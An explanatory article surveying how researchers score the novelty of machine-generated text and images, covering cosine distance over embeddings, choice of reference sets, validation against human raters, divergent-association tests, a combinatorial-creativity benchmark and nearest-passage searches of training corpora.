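# Measuring the novelty of machine-generated text and images: semantic distance, embedding dissimilarity and discriminator-based scores

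## What a novelty score is made of

A novelty score is a number for how much a text or an image differs from other works. Researchers compute these scores mostly for the output of generative models, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, because a model can write thousands of stories in an afternoon, more than a panel of readers can judge. They use the scores to compare models, look for copying, and check whether people who use the same writing assistant are starting to write alike. Some methods count shared word sequences. Others measure distances between lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to each work, or how uncertain a classifier is about a painting's style. All of these methods measure only difference, so a terrible story can still get a high score.

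In Franz Kafka's very short story *Give It Up!*, a man walking to the station in a town he barely knows asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave the first part of the story to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, and had it write the rest. In one of its endings, the policeman smiles, points down the street and tells the man to take the second left and cross a square. Is this ending new?

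The novelty of a generated text depends on what it is compared with. A model's ending to a Kafka story can be entirely new compared with Kafka's own, because it reproduces nothing of the original, and still be close to a cliché among the model's other attempts. Xu and colleagues sampled 100 endings to one such story. In 50 of them the policeman sends the man down the second left, in another 18 he sends him down the second right, and in 16 the directions include a bakery. A reader may find the first of these endings fresh and be bored by the tenth.

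### Three choices

Anyone who builds a novelty score has to settle three things: a reference set, a representation and a comparison rule.

The reference set is the collection of works that the score compares a new work with. For the Kafka ending, it could be Kafka's original, GPT-4's training text, the whole web, or the other 99 endings.

The representation is the form in which the computer handles each work. If it handles a story as words, it can count how often "bakery" appears, but it will struggle to recognize that two endings both have the policeman offering to walk the man to the station, because they can describe this with hardly a word in common. Pixels pose a similar problem for images. Shifting a photograph slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel, but a viewer sees the same picture. Many scores therefore use embeddings, the lists of numbers mentioned above, and some use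 the output of a classifier, such as the probability it gives to each style of painting.

The comparison rule turns the separate comparisons into one number. It might take the closest match, the average over the whole set, or the share of word sequences with no match.

| Kind of score | Reference set | Representation | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a prompt | the prompt alone | embeddings | distance between the two |
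| Distance from a training corpus | passages the model learned from | embeddings | distance to the closest passage |
| Overlap with the web | a very large body of web text | word sequences | share of sequences without a match |
| Distance from rival answers | other answers to the same prompt | plot events | how often the same event recurs |
| Rarity of an image | a collection of images | embeddings | how empty the surrounding region is |
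| Style ambiguity | paintings with style labels | a classifier's probabilities | how evenly the probabilities spread |

The last row belongs with discriminator-based scores. A discriminator is a classifier trained to tell existing works from generated ones, and sometimes also to classify their style.

The right choices depend on how the score will be used. A test for copying depends on the closest match in a huge corpus, not the average distance to everything else. A teacher with forty essays on the same topic would compare each one with the other thirty-nine.

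### Novelty and its neighbours

Novelty is how much a work differs from a stated set of other works. People confuse several related ideas with it, mostly because of the word "creative".

In 2012, Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set down what psychologists call the standard definition of creativity. Abraham (2023), in *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*, quotes it: "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness." Effectiveness is also called usefulness, fit or value, among other names. The second condition is needed because rare answers can come from ignorance, randomness or delusion, which Abraham says early researchers already warned about. If originality were the only condition, a string of random letters would count as creative, because it is about as far from existing literature as a text can get.

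Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, propose measuring creativity as a weighted geometric mean of utility and originality, C = U^α × O^β with α + β = 1, which is zero if either is zero. If the two were added instead, an aeroplane made of cinderblocks would score high for originality alone, and a reinvented wheel would score high for utility alone. A novelty score can supply at most the O in that formula. Some researchers would leave out the U. Robert Weisberg, whom Abraham also discusses, drops value because judgements of it change from one period to the next. But he requires the novelty to be *intentional*, which the distance between two texts cannot establish.

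The standard definition also does not specify the reference set. Colin (2017) makes this criticism in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* with two examples. Betty, a New Caledonian crow, built a tool she had never made before and had never seen another crow make. Van Gogh's paintings count as original compared with the history of art and the artists of his time. Both are creative under the definition, but Colin holds that they differ in kind because the two judgements use different comparisons.

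The philosopher Margaret Boden had already named the two ends of this range. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's remark is imaginative even though Shakespeare had the idea first. Boden calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative. Both kinds of idea must also be surprising and valuable, so the P/H distinction concerns only newness.

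A novelty score turns this distinction into a choice between two reference sets. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, studied AI agents that enter machine-learning competitions. To measure P-creativity, they compared each solution with the agent's own earlier solutions in the same run. To measure H-creativity, they compared it with the public human solutions to that competition, which numbered between 877 and 3,747. Both sets are narrower than Boden's definitions require. An idea is new to Boden's girl only if it appears nowhere in her lifetime of reading and talking. The agent's set holds at most ten attempts, although its underlying model may well have seen many of the human solutions in training. The human solutions are a good sample of what people tried on one problem, but they don't cover everything people have thought of in history.

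Surprise is the gap between what an observer expected and what happens. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2022) review ways of computing it in *DeepCreativity*, and nearly all of them need a model of expectation in addition to a set of works. Low probability alone doesn't make an outcome surprising. If ten outcomes are equally likely, each is improbable, but nobody is surprised when one of them happens. Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argue in *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* that novelty and surprise can occur separately in music, since a piece may be far from everything in the reference corpus yet predictable from one bar to the next, or keep to a familiar style yet constantly break expectations. They also report contrary evidence from an earlier study, in which 43 listeners judged unfinished pieces and their ratings of novelty and surprise were statistically indistinguishable.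 They answer that the pieces were only sketches and that listeners can hardly separate the two by introspection, but they have no listener data of their own and leave the question open. If they are right about introspection, a rater asked about novelty may be reporting surprise.

Diversity is how much the members of a set differ from each other. The hundred Kafka endings all differ from Kafka's but mostly resemble one another, so their novelty relative to the original is high and their diversity is low.

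The absence of verbatim copying is a much weaker condition than novelty. Xu and colleagues criticise a definition under which a text is novel if the model did not copy it from its training data. GPT-4's endings would meet this definition, although a human reader would find them conventional and Kafka's ending unusual. The condition can also be too strict, since a collage consists of copied pieces but may resemble no earlier picture as a whole.

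### Embeddings and cosine distance

An encoder is a network that turns a text or an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that a computer can compare items numerically. A good encoder produces similar embeddings for similar items.

The idea is older than today's encoders and is easiest to see with single words. In *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, Beaty and Johnson (2020) explain that "hammer" and "nail" tend to occur in similar contexts, unlike "hammer" and "tissue", and that a program can learn this by counting. Suppose it counts how often each word appears in carpentry manuals and in medical leaflets, and gets (9, 1) for "hammer", (8, 2) for "nail" and (1, 9) for "tissue" (these counts are invented). If we draw each pair of numbers as an arrow on a sheet of paper, the arrows for "hammer" and "nail" point almost the same way, and the arrow for "tissue" points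 in a very different direction.

Cosine distance measures that difference in direction:

cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The distance between "hammer" and "nail" is 1 − 74/74.7, or about 0.01, and the distance between "hammer" and "tissue" is 1 − 18/82, or about 0.78. The distance is 0 when two arrows point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles, and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The arrows' lengths don't affect it. If "tissue" turned up twice as often in both kinds of document, its list would be (2, 18), and its distance to "hammer" would still be 0.78.

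Modern encoders learn to produce their lists of numbers instead of counting. Each list has hundreds or thousands of entries and can represent a whole paragraph or picture, but the distance between lists is calculated the same way. Researchers call the distance between two texts semantic distance when they interpret it as a difference in meaning, which assumes that the encoder captures meaning. Xu and colleagues consider embeddings of entire documents too coarse for fiction, where the novelty may be in a plot detail. Distances also have no fixed unit, so 0.3 may be a large distance from one encoder and what any two English paragraphs would get from another.

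### One item, three references

Suppose an encoder with only two entries gives a generated item the embedding (1, 0), and the reference set has three works: (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). All four arrows have length 1, so the cosine is just the sum of the products. The three distances are

- 1 − 0.8 = 0.2
- 1 − 0 = 1.0
- 1 − (−0.6) = 1.6

The nearest-neighbour rule takes the smallest distance, 0.2. The mean rule gives 2.8/3, about 0.93. The centroid rule averages the references into one point, roughly (0.07, 0.80), and measures the item's distance from that point, about 0.92. On a scale where 0 is a duplicate, the nearest-neighbour rule makes the item look derivative, while the other two rules make the same item, compared with the same references, look largely unrelated to what came before.

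Suppose we now add an exact copy of the item, (1, 0), to the reference set. The nearest-neighbour distance correctly falls to 0, but the mean falls only to 0.70 and the centroid distance to 0.55, so a plagiarised work could still score as fairly new on either of these two measures. A weakness of the nearest-neighbour rule is that adding works to the reference set can lower the score but never raise it. A story will tend to look less novel against ten million passages than against ten thousand, so scores from corpora of different sizes are not comparable. An oddity of the centroid is that the average of many works may lie in a region that contains none.

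None of the three rules measures diversity. If a model produced the item (1, 0) a hundred times, every copy would still have a mean distance of 0.93 from the original three references, even though the distance between any two copies would be 0. Bhushan and colleagues computed nearest-neighbour, mean and centroid distances for the same solutions and found that some matched human judgement better than others.

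### Checking a score against people

Researchers usually test a score by asking people to rate the same works. Beaty and Johnson describe the common procedure for short answers, such as unusual uses for a box. A few raters, often undergraduates, get brief training and then mark each answer from 1 (not at all creative) to 5 (very creative). Researchers deliberately give them little guidance on what counts as creative, because they want the raters' own sense of it. The raters then disagree, and they tire when there are thousands of answers to mark.

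The wording of the question put to raters matters as much as the scale. An originality rating is usually the average of several raters' judgements of how new or unusual a work is. But Beaty and Johnson had raters judge creativity, Xu and colleagues asked how surprising each part of a story was, and Bhushan and colleagues asked whether a solution was meaningfully different from the ones before it. A measure that agrees with one of these judgements does not necessarily agree with the others.

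Before comparing a score with human ratings, one has to know whether the raters agree with each other. For two raters who sort works into categories, the common measure is Cohen's kappa, (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If they agree on 80% of the works and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for larger panels and ordered scales. For both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three annotators in Bhushan and colleagues' study reached an alpha of 0.724. Agreement can vary a lot between questions about the same text. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, 2026), two people rated the quality, not the novelty, of passages that models had written to fill gaps in stories. Kappa was 0.717 for how smoothly the passage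 joined the surrounding text and 0.490 for whether it kept the story consistent.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's version, common in this field, compares rank orders. It is 1 when the score and the raters put the works in the same order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Xu and colleagues had four people grade 159 segments from nine machine-written stories on a three-point scale of surprise. The raters' alpha was 0.68, and their average grade correlated with the automatic score at 0.55, which when squared gives only about 30% of the variation in rank. Single raters did no better, correlating with the average of the other three at between 0.38 and 0.49. This comparison slightly favors the score, because an average of four people is steadier than an average of three. Segments from the same nine stories also aren't fully independent evidence. It is still the right comparison,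 because disagreement among raters limits how closely any score can correlate with their average. If that average has a reliability of 0.7, even a perfect measure of what the raters have in common would be expected to correlate with it at about √0.7, or 0.84.

### Single works and averages

A reported correlation can also mean different things depending on what each data point is. With a hundred stories from each of several models, a researcher can treat every story as a point and test whether higher-scoring stories got higher ratings. The researcher can also average first, so that each model becomes one point with a mean score and a mean rating. The second correlation is often far higher.

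The reason is noise. Say that a story's score is its model's general level plus something peculiar to the story, that the same holds for its rating, and that the two peculiar parts are unrelated. Write B for the variance between models and W for the variance among stories from the same model, and let both be the same for scores and ratings. Then

correlation across single stories = B / (B + W)

correlation across averages of n stories = B / (B + W/n)

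With B = 1, W = 9 and n = 100, the first is 0.10 and the second is about 0.92, so the score is nearly useless for picking out a novel story but very good for ranking the models.

Automatic scores for machine translation have long matched human judgement more closely across whole systems than on single segments. BLEU scores a machine translation by counting the word sequences it shares with a human one. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that, for translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human judgement was above 0.9 across systems and below 0.5 on single segments. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of text metrics, reports the same tendency in other studies.

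Beaty and Johnson cite an experiment with people rather than models, in which participants whose answers were semantically further from the cue word also did better on other measures of creativity. This result compares participants with one another, so it doesn't show whether a given person's most distant answer was also their most original.

Averaging does not make every score reliable, either. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, studied ROUGE, which measures the overlap between a machine summary and a reference summary. When they kept only pairs of systems with close scores, as is common in practice, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgement was near 0. The formula above shows the same effect, since reducing B to 0.01 with W and n unchanged lowers the result from 0.92 back to 0.10.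 Across 20 models of very different sizes, Hossain and colleagues found only weak correlations between standard overlap metrics and quality ratings from an LLM judge, a language model that rates works in place of a person.

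## Distance between a prompt and an answer: scoring short ideas

In the alternate uses task, people get a few minutes to name unusual uses for a common object, such as a brick. The test dates from J. P. Guilford's work in the 1960s, and psychologists still use it to measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different answers to an open question. Most answers are a few words long and a single study can collect thousands of them, so the task was an obvious place to start automating originality scores.

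The usual method is to embed the name of the object and the answer, then take the cosine distance between the two. In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who would use a shovel to "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase". The embeddings of the object and the answer are 68 degrees apart. The cosine of 68 degrees is 0.37, so the answer scores 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. They also quote a published single-word example, in which "coffee" is 0.46 from "drink" and 0.93 from "write". Responding to "coffee" with "write" therefore scores about twice as high as responding with "drink".

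### Remote or just irrelevant

The prompt is the whole reference set here, so the method assumes that an answer is original if it is remote from the prompt. The idea comes from Sarnoff Mednick's 1962 associative theory of creativity, which holds that creative people are better at connecting ideas that are far apart in memory. But the distance between two words doesn't show whether anyone has found a connection between them.

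An irrelevant answer can score as high as a creative one. "Thursday" isn't a use for a brick, but it should get a high score because the two words rarely appear in the same contexts. The coffee example has the same problem. At a distance of 0.93, the two arrows are nearly at right angles, which is about where completely unrelated words end up. We can imagine a connection, such as a novelist who can't write without coffee, but the score doesn't depend on whether there is one.

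*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Heinen and Johnson in which people responded to a noun with a verb. Random verbs scored highest on novelty and lowest on appropriateness, common verbs did the opposite, and creative responses were in between. If that holds generally, a score that keeps rising with distance will rank nonsense above the best answers.

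The assumption also fails in the other direction, when a common answer is far from the prompt. In *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021) mention using a paper clip to change the card in a smartphone, an answer that was rare ten years earlier but had become one of the most common by the time they were writing. Paper clips and smartphones have little else to do with each other, so their embeddings are probably far apart. An encoder that isn't retrained also gives the answer the same distance in both years, even though the answer had become ordinary.

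Some early methods also ignored word order. Olson and colleagues point out that using a pen to "break a record" is more original than using it to "record a break", but a program that only checks which words occur gives both the same score.

### Ten unrelated words

Olson and colleagues wanted a test without these complications, so they dropped the object and the phrases. In their Divergent Association Task, a person names ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. The program keeps the first seven valid words, which form 21 pairs, and calculates

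score = 100 × the average cosine distance over the 21 pairs

One person in their study wrote arm, eyes, feet, hand, head, leg and body, and scored 50. Another wrote hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato and violin, and scored 95. The average score was about 78. Strictly speaking, the score measures diversity, since it uses each word's distance from the person's other words and not from a prompt.

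The test takes about 90 seconds, and people who took it twice, two weeks apart, got similar scores (a correlation of 0.73). In the first sample, scores correlated with human originality ratings on the alternate uses task at 0.32, or 0.50 among the participants who had followed the instructions most closely. In a later sample, where each person gave just one use for each of two objects, the correlation was 0.13. Even a high correlation with the alternate uses task would be only limited evidence that the test measures creativity. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, cite two meta-analyses in which alternate uses scores correlated with self-reported creative achievement at only about 0.17 and 0.22.

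A more basic problem for language models is that a program can do well on this test without any creativity. Nakajima and colleagues drew nouns at random from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and scored them the same way as the models' lists. No family of models beat the random nouns at any temperature they tried (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are). Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple greedy algorithm, which builds a list by maximizing distance at each step. It averaged 94.1, compared with 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models.

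The scores still carry some information about models. Schapiro and colleagues tested 55 models and found that their scores correlated with three creative-writing benchmarks at 0.49, 0.76 and 0.61. The correlations remained significant after correcting for general ability, measured with a broad knowledge test. This doesn't contradict the case of the random word generator, which can't write stories and so isn't among the 55. Among those models, the ones that list words more distant in meaning also tend to write better-liked fiction. These correlations also compare whole models, which usually gives stronger results than comparing single answers.

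The test did not predict whether a model gives varied answers when asked the same open question repeatedly. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, but it included the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put "justice" in all 40. Schapiro and colleagues also compared five base models with versions further trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions scored higher on average, 81.4 against 77.4, meaning the words within each list were further apart. But their lists were more alike, with only 97 different words over 40 lists, compared with 296 for the base models.

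Nakajima and colleagues address this by bringing back a prompt. A model gets a cue word, such as "unity", and has to name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible but all associated with the cue. Novelty is still the average distance between the words. A second score, appropriateness, rises as the words get closer to the cue, and a model's lists have to be more appropriate than random nouns before their novelty counts. With this change, smaller model families often came out as the most creative, while the more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue and varied less. The change is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with the alternate uses score, which also uses the cosine between the prompt and the answer. There, a large distance counts as originality, whereas here it means that the answer is off topic.

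### Learning from the raters

A more direct way to predict human ratings is to train a model on them. Open Creativity Scoring, a free website for scoring tests like these, offers both this method and the older semantic scoring. Its *Semantic Scoring* page credits the older method to Dumas, Organisciak and Doherty, who compared text-mining scores with human ratings in 2021. The site now labels that method "legacy" and recommends Ocsai, a language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on alternate uses answers and people's ratings of them.

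Domanti and colleagues cite earlier studies in which semantic distance correlated with human ratings at 0.20 and Ocsai at up to 0.813. Semantic distance therefore accounts for 4% of the variation in the ratings, and Ocsai for up to 66%. On these figures, semantic distance is close to useless for scoring a single answer, though it does better when researchers compare people's average scores.

The trained model does much better because it can learn more of what raters look for than distance from the prompt can capture. Raters usually judge how uncommon an answer is among all the answers, how remote it is from ordinary thinking about the object, and how clever it is, which includes being funny. Distance from the prompt can capture only the second, at best. Ocsai was developed with 27,217 rated answers from nine datasets. From such a collection, a model can learn that many people suggest using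 a brick as a doorstop and get low marks for it, that "Thursday" is not a use, and that "break a record" is a joke. In effect, its reference set is thousands of earlier answers instead of the prompt alone, though nobody can inspect those answers in the score the way one can look up a nearest neighbour.

A model trained on human ratings can also learn whatever else affected those ratings. If the raters were undergraduates in one country, the model learns what undergraduates there found original. If they rated the answers before people used paper clips on phones, the model may keep scoring that use as original after it has become common. If they gave higher marks to detailed answers, the model will too. Open Creativity Scoring describes 0.81 as approaching the level at which human raters agree with each other. That is a real achievement, but the answers behind the figure seem to come from the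 same nine studies that supplied the training data. Matching the marks of new raters, on new objects and in a new language, would be a harder test.

### Longer answers

Domanti and colleagues ran such a test in Italian. They gave 81 psychology students three minutes each to name uses for a shoe and for a fork, and put the same task to ChatGPT-4o in 81 separate chats in March 2025. The students gave 1,265 answers and ChatGPT gave 3,548. Two trained raters who didn't know where the answers came from marked each one from 1 to 5, and their marks agreed closely. The researchers then scored the same answers automatically with Ocsai, with a similar trained model called CLAUS, and with GPT-4o itself, which got the same instructions as the human raters.

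Ocsai's marks correlated with the human marks at 0.59 on the students' answers, but at only 0.28 on all the answers together. This is partly because the raters gave 94% of the answers a 2, which left little variation for any scorer to match. But the scorers also disagreed with the raters about who was more original, and the length of the answers played a part in that disagreement.

People tend to give an alternate use in a few words, while chatbots tend to add an explanation. One chatbot answer from an earlier study began with "Portable Zen Garden" and then described filling the shoe with fine sand, adding pebbles and making a small rake out of toothpicks. To see how much this extra text affected the scores, Domanti and colleagues cut every answer down to its core idea ("portable Zen garden") and ran the scorers again. They had also split the students into a more creative and a less creative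 half. The average marks were as follows.

| Scorer | Text | ChatGPT-4o | More creative students | Less creative students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | full answer | 1.99 | 2.11 | 1.96 |
| Ocsai | full answer | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| Ocsai | core idea | 2.77 | 2.80 | 2.46 |
| CLAUS | full answer | 3.31 | 3.09 | 2.96 |
| CLAUS | core idea | 3.02 | 3.10 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4o | full answer | 3.49 | 3.07 | 2.37 |
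| GPT-4o | core idea | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.04 |

All three scorers ranked ChatGPT first when they scored the full answers. When they scored only the core ideas, the more creative students came first, although the difference was not statistically significant for Ocsai. GPT-4o's ratings of its own ideas fell by 1.43 points on a five-point scale when the explanations were removed.

The split makes this reversal look cleaner than it is. Domanti and colleagues repeated the split for each automatic scorer using that scorer's own marks, so the "more creative" students are partly just the ones it happened to rate highly. If we average the two halves instead, ChatGPT's lead shrinks from 0.21 points to 0.14 under Ocsai and from nearly 0.3 to zero under CLAUS. Under GPT-4o, a lead of 0.77 points becomes a deficit of 0.35. So length mattered for all three scorers, but for Ocsai it explains only about a third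 of the gap. Earlier results for Ocsai were mixed. In one study that Domanti and colleagues discuss, correcting for the number of characters greatly reduced the advantage Ocsai gave to answers written with ChatGPT's help. In another, Ocsai still scored chatbot ideas higher when it was given only the core of each idea.

The shorter version also may not be the right one to score. The toothpick rake may be the most charming thing about the shoe garden, and cutting it removes part of the idea along with the padding. The human raters never marked the core ideas, so we don't know how far their own marks would have fallen. They did read the full answers, and still preferred the more creative students.

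Plain semantic distance can change with the length of an answer even when the idea stays the same. Olson and colleagues note that using a magazine to "do a collage" gets a different score from using it to cut out pieces and glue them to a poster for a collage. *A mad method to assess idea novelty* proposes maximum associative distance, which scores an answer by the part furthest from the prompt, so adding ordinary words doesn't lower the score. This measure matches human ratings more closely than plain semantic distance does, especially for answers of several words, but a longer answer still has more chances to include something remote.

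### Association, analogy and blending

Distance can also be one part of a larger score that checks whether an answer makes sense. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, built a benchmark called KOMBINE around pairs of things with no known relationship, such as a blue whale and a mattress. They tested 35 models on it, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The benchmark has three tasks:

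- In association, the model links the two things through a chain of true statements. Claude Opus 5 got from radio to the Milky Way by way of the song "Vincent", Vincent van Gogh and *The Starry Night*.
- In analogy, it finds a structure that both things share and uses it to invent something. A whale hosts barnacles and a mattress hosts dust mites, so Claude Fable 5 took the vacuum cleaner from the mattress's side and invented a drone that grooms whales.
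- In blending, it merges the two into a single new concept. Claude Opus 4.5 combined Adam Smith with bacteria to get a "market colony", in which local signals coordinate the whole without central control.

Language models judge whether an answer is valid, for instance whether every statement in the chain is true. Surprise is the embedding distance between the things the answer connects, such as neighbouring links in the chain. Originality is the average embedding distance from an answer's elements to the five closest elements in other answers to the same question, so the reference set is no longer just the prompt. An answer that fails the validity check gets zero on every measure, so an answer like "Thursday" gets no credit for being distant.

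On average, the models produced a valid association 59.0% of the time, a valid analogy 53.4% of the time and a valid blend 43.4% of the time. The rates for the 75 people who did the same tasks were 22.1%, 32.9% and 12.8%, and their overall score was lower than every model's. The lower score doesn't mean that their ideas were less original, because invalid and skipped answers counted as zero originality, and most of the human answers were invalid or skipped. The participants were also online volunteers, not scientists or artists, working with an unfamiliar and rather fussy format.

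Schapiro and colleagues then checked whether the results depended on the encoder by recalculating all the distances with two other encoders from different families. The three encoders ranked the models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.998 between any two rankings, so the leaderboard is unlikely to reflect the quirks of one encoder.

But much of that stability probably comes from the zeros given to invalid chains. In the association task, the top model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 24.6 out of 100 for originality, and 77.4% of its chains were valid. The bottom model, GLM-4.5-Air, scored 9.7, with 29.8% valid. Dividing originality by validity gives about 0.32 for Claude and 0.33 for GLM, so their valid chains were about equally original, and nearly all of the gap in "originality" was a gap in accuracy. The validity judgements don't involve embeddings, so changing the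 encoder doesn't affect them. Scores based only on distances are less stable. When Nakajima and colleagues changed encoders on the Divergent Association Task, the old and new scores correlated at 0.73.

Agreement among encoders means that a ranking doesn't depend on which one we picked, but it doesn't show that the score measures originality. A ranking of models by answer length, for example, would be the same with every encoder. Encoders also learn from similar kinds of text, so they can share mistakes. If they all place paper clips far from smartphones, they will all overrate the same unoriginal answer. To find out whether a score tracks originality, we need people's judgements of originality.

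KOMBINE has few human judgements. One of the researchers marked 60 answers without seeing which model had written them, and agreed with the majority of the judging models on 66% of the decisions, or 75% where those models were unanimous. The researcher judged whether the analogies and blends were coherent and properly put together. Nobody rated how surprising or original they were, so the two embedding-based parts of the score have not been compared with human opinion.

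## Distance to the nearest passage in a training corpus

The most direct way to find out whether a language model's output is new is to search the text it was trained on. Earlier searches mostly looked for shared word sequences, so they missed passages that the model had reworded. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Attributability*, searched by meaning instead and counted an output as novel if no passage in the training text meant roughly the same thing.

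They tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and publishes open AI models. The versions they used have 360 million or 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and are far weaker than today's leading models. But Hugging Face published the models' training text, which the search requires.

Write y for the output, D for the training corpus, d for one passage in it and φ for the encoder. The definition is then

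novelty(y) = the minimum, over all d in D, of 1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))

This is the nearest-neighbour distance, with the whole training corpus as the reference set.

### Three stages

Comparing every output with every passage token by token would take far too long, so the first stage selects a small set of candidate passages. Davydov and colleagues split the corpus into chunks of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with an overlap of 50 tokens between neighbouring chunks. A compact encoder called GIST gives each chunk an embedding. For each output, the search returns the 100 chunks closest to it by cosine distance. Embedding both families' corpora took nearly 8,000 hours on H100 processors, but this only has to be done once. Scoring all the models on one set of questions afterwards took about an hour and a half of H100 time.

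A single embedding of 512 tokens loses detail, so the second stage uses a more precise program, ColBERTv2, to compare the output with the 100 candidates. ColBERTv2 gives each token its own embedding, pairs each token of the output with the most similar token in the candidate, and adds up the similarities. The researchers divide this sum by the number of tokens so that longer outputs don't get higher scores just for being longer. They also cut the outputs and candidates into pieces of equal length, repeat the comparison at lengths from 50 to 500 tokens, and count only the best match.

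The third stage, which the researchers call calibration, makes the result interpretable. They run human writing from outside the training corpus through the same search, then divide the model's similarity by the median similarity of the human texts. A result of 1 means that the output is as close to the corpus as typical human writing. Lower results mean more novelty, so the scale runs in the opposite direction from the definition.

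Suppose, with invented numbers, that three human texts of 100 tokens have best-match similarities of 0.56, 0.60 and 0.66, so the median is 0.60. A model's output of the same length has a similarity of 0.72. Dividing by the human median gives a calibrated similarity of 0.72/0.60 = 1.20, or 20% above the median. At 400 tokens, the human median is 0.80 and another output has a similarity of 0.76, which gives 0.95. The second output looks less novel than the first by raw similarity, but after calibration it is the more novel of the two, and slightly more novel than the typical human text of its length.

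If the first stage misses the passage that an output resembles, the second stage can't recover it, and the output looks more novel than it is. Davydov and colleagues checked whether 100 candidates were enough by looking at where the passages finally chosen as closest had ranked in the first stage. Most came from the top 20, and very few from places 90 to 100. A longer list would therefore probably change little, though this check can't detect a relevant passage that GIST ranked far below the top 100.

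### Why raw similarities mislead

Davydov and colleagues found that the similarity between the corpus and human text from outside it changed systematically with the experimental conditions, including length. This similarity should be low and constant at every length. Some of the variation comes from the redundancy of language, since any long passage will resemble something in the corpus, and the rest comes from the search.

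A sentence's position in a document affects how easily a search finds it. For *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of documents for 250 factual questions and compared retrieval models' scores for them. A sentence containing the answer scored higher alone than with the rest of its article attached, and higher at the start of a document than at the end. Spelling also mattered, and "esteban gomez" failed to match "estevao gomes". In the hardest test, one document repeated the name from the question but had no answer, and the other had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. ColBERTv2 scored the document with the answer higher in only 7.6% of pairs, and most of the other models did worse.

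That figure doesn't carry over directly to the SmolLM search, which compares passages with passages instead of questions with answers, and cuts them to the same length before the final comparison. Davydov and colleagues tested the effect of position in their first stage. They took a sentence from near the middle of each of 9,518 documents, moved the chunk boundaries around it, and checked whether the chunk containing it still ranked first. The median rank stayed at 1, and even with the sentence at the end of its chunk, the average rank got worse by only about one place. But they ranked only the 4 to 14 chunks of a single document, and in the full corpus the right chunk would have to outrank far more chunks. The search text was also an exact copy of the sentence, and a paraphrase would be harder to find.

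A chunk that changes subject halfway causes another problem, because its single embedding has to cover both subjects. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that shifts of meaning within a text are the main predictor of how tightly embeddings bunch together, and that length alone matters less. A web page that goes from a recipe to the cook's childhood may therefore be a poor match for an output that retells only the recipe.

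Embeddings can also all point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) imagines an encoder for which two random words have an average cosine similarity of 0.99. For this encoder, even a similarity as high as 0.95 would mean that two items are less alike than random words. Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting the average similarity of random words, an earlier method similar to the calibration against human text.

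A few oversized entries can cause the crowding. For example, the invented embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or 0.98, although their second entries are opposites. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 encoders and found this crowding in nine of them. The best alternative to cosine raised the correlation with labelled similarities by an average of 0.055 for those nine, but by only 0.001 for the ten with well-spread embeddings. One such alternative compares only the rank order of the entries, so a huge entry can't dominate. Most of the encoders trained specifically for comparing texts were among the ten with well-spread embeddings. GIST wasn't among the 19, but it is an encoder of that type, so cosine is probably a reasonable choice for the first stage.

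Even well-spread embeddings can have hubs, items that appear among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, found hubs among 268 blank texts in a collection of newsgroup messages. Ten of the blank texts were each among the ten nearest neighbours of more than 100 other messages, while another 252 were not among the ten nearest neighbours of any message. Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data, where they are fairly close to everything without being about anything in particular. Training on more text didn't remove them from this collection, but transforming the embeddings afterwards reduced hubness by 69% to 83%.

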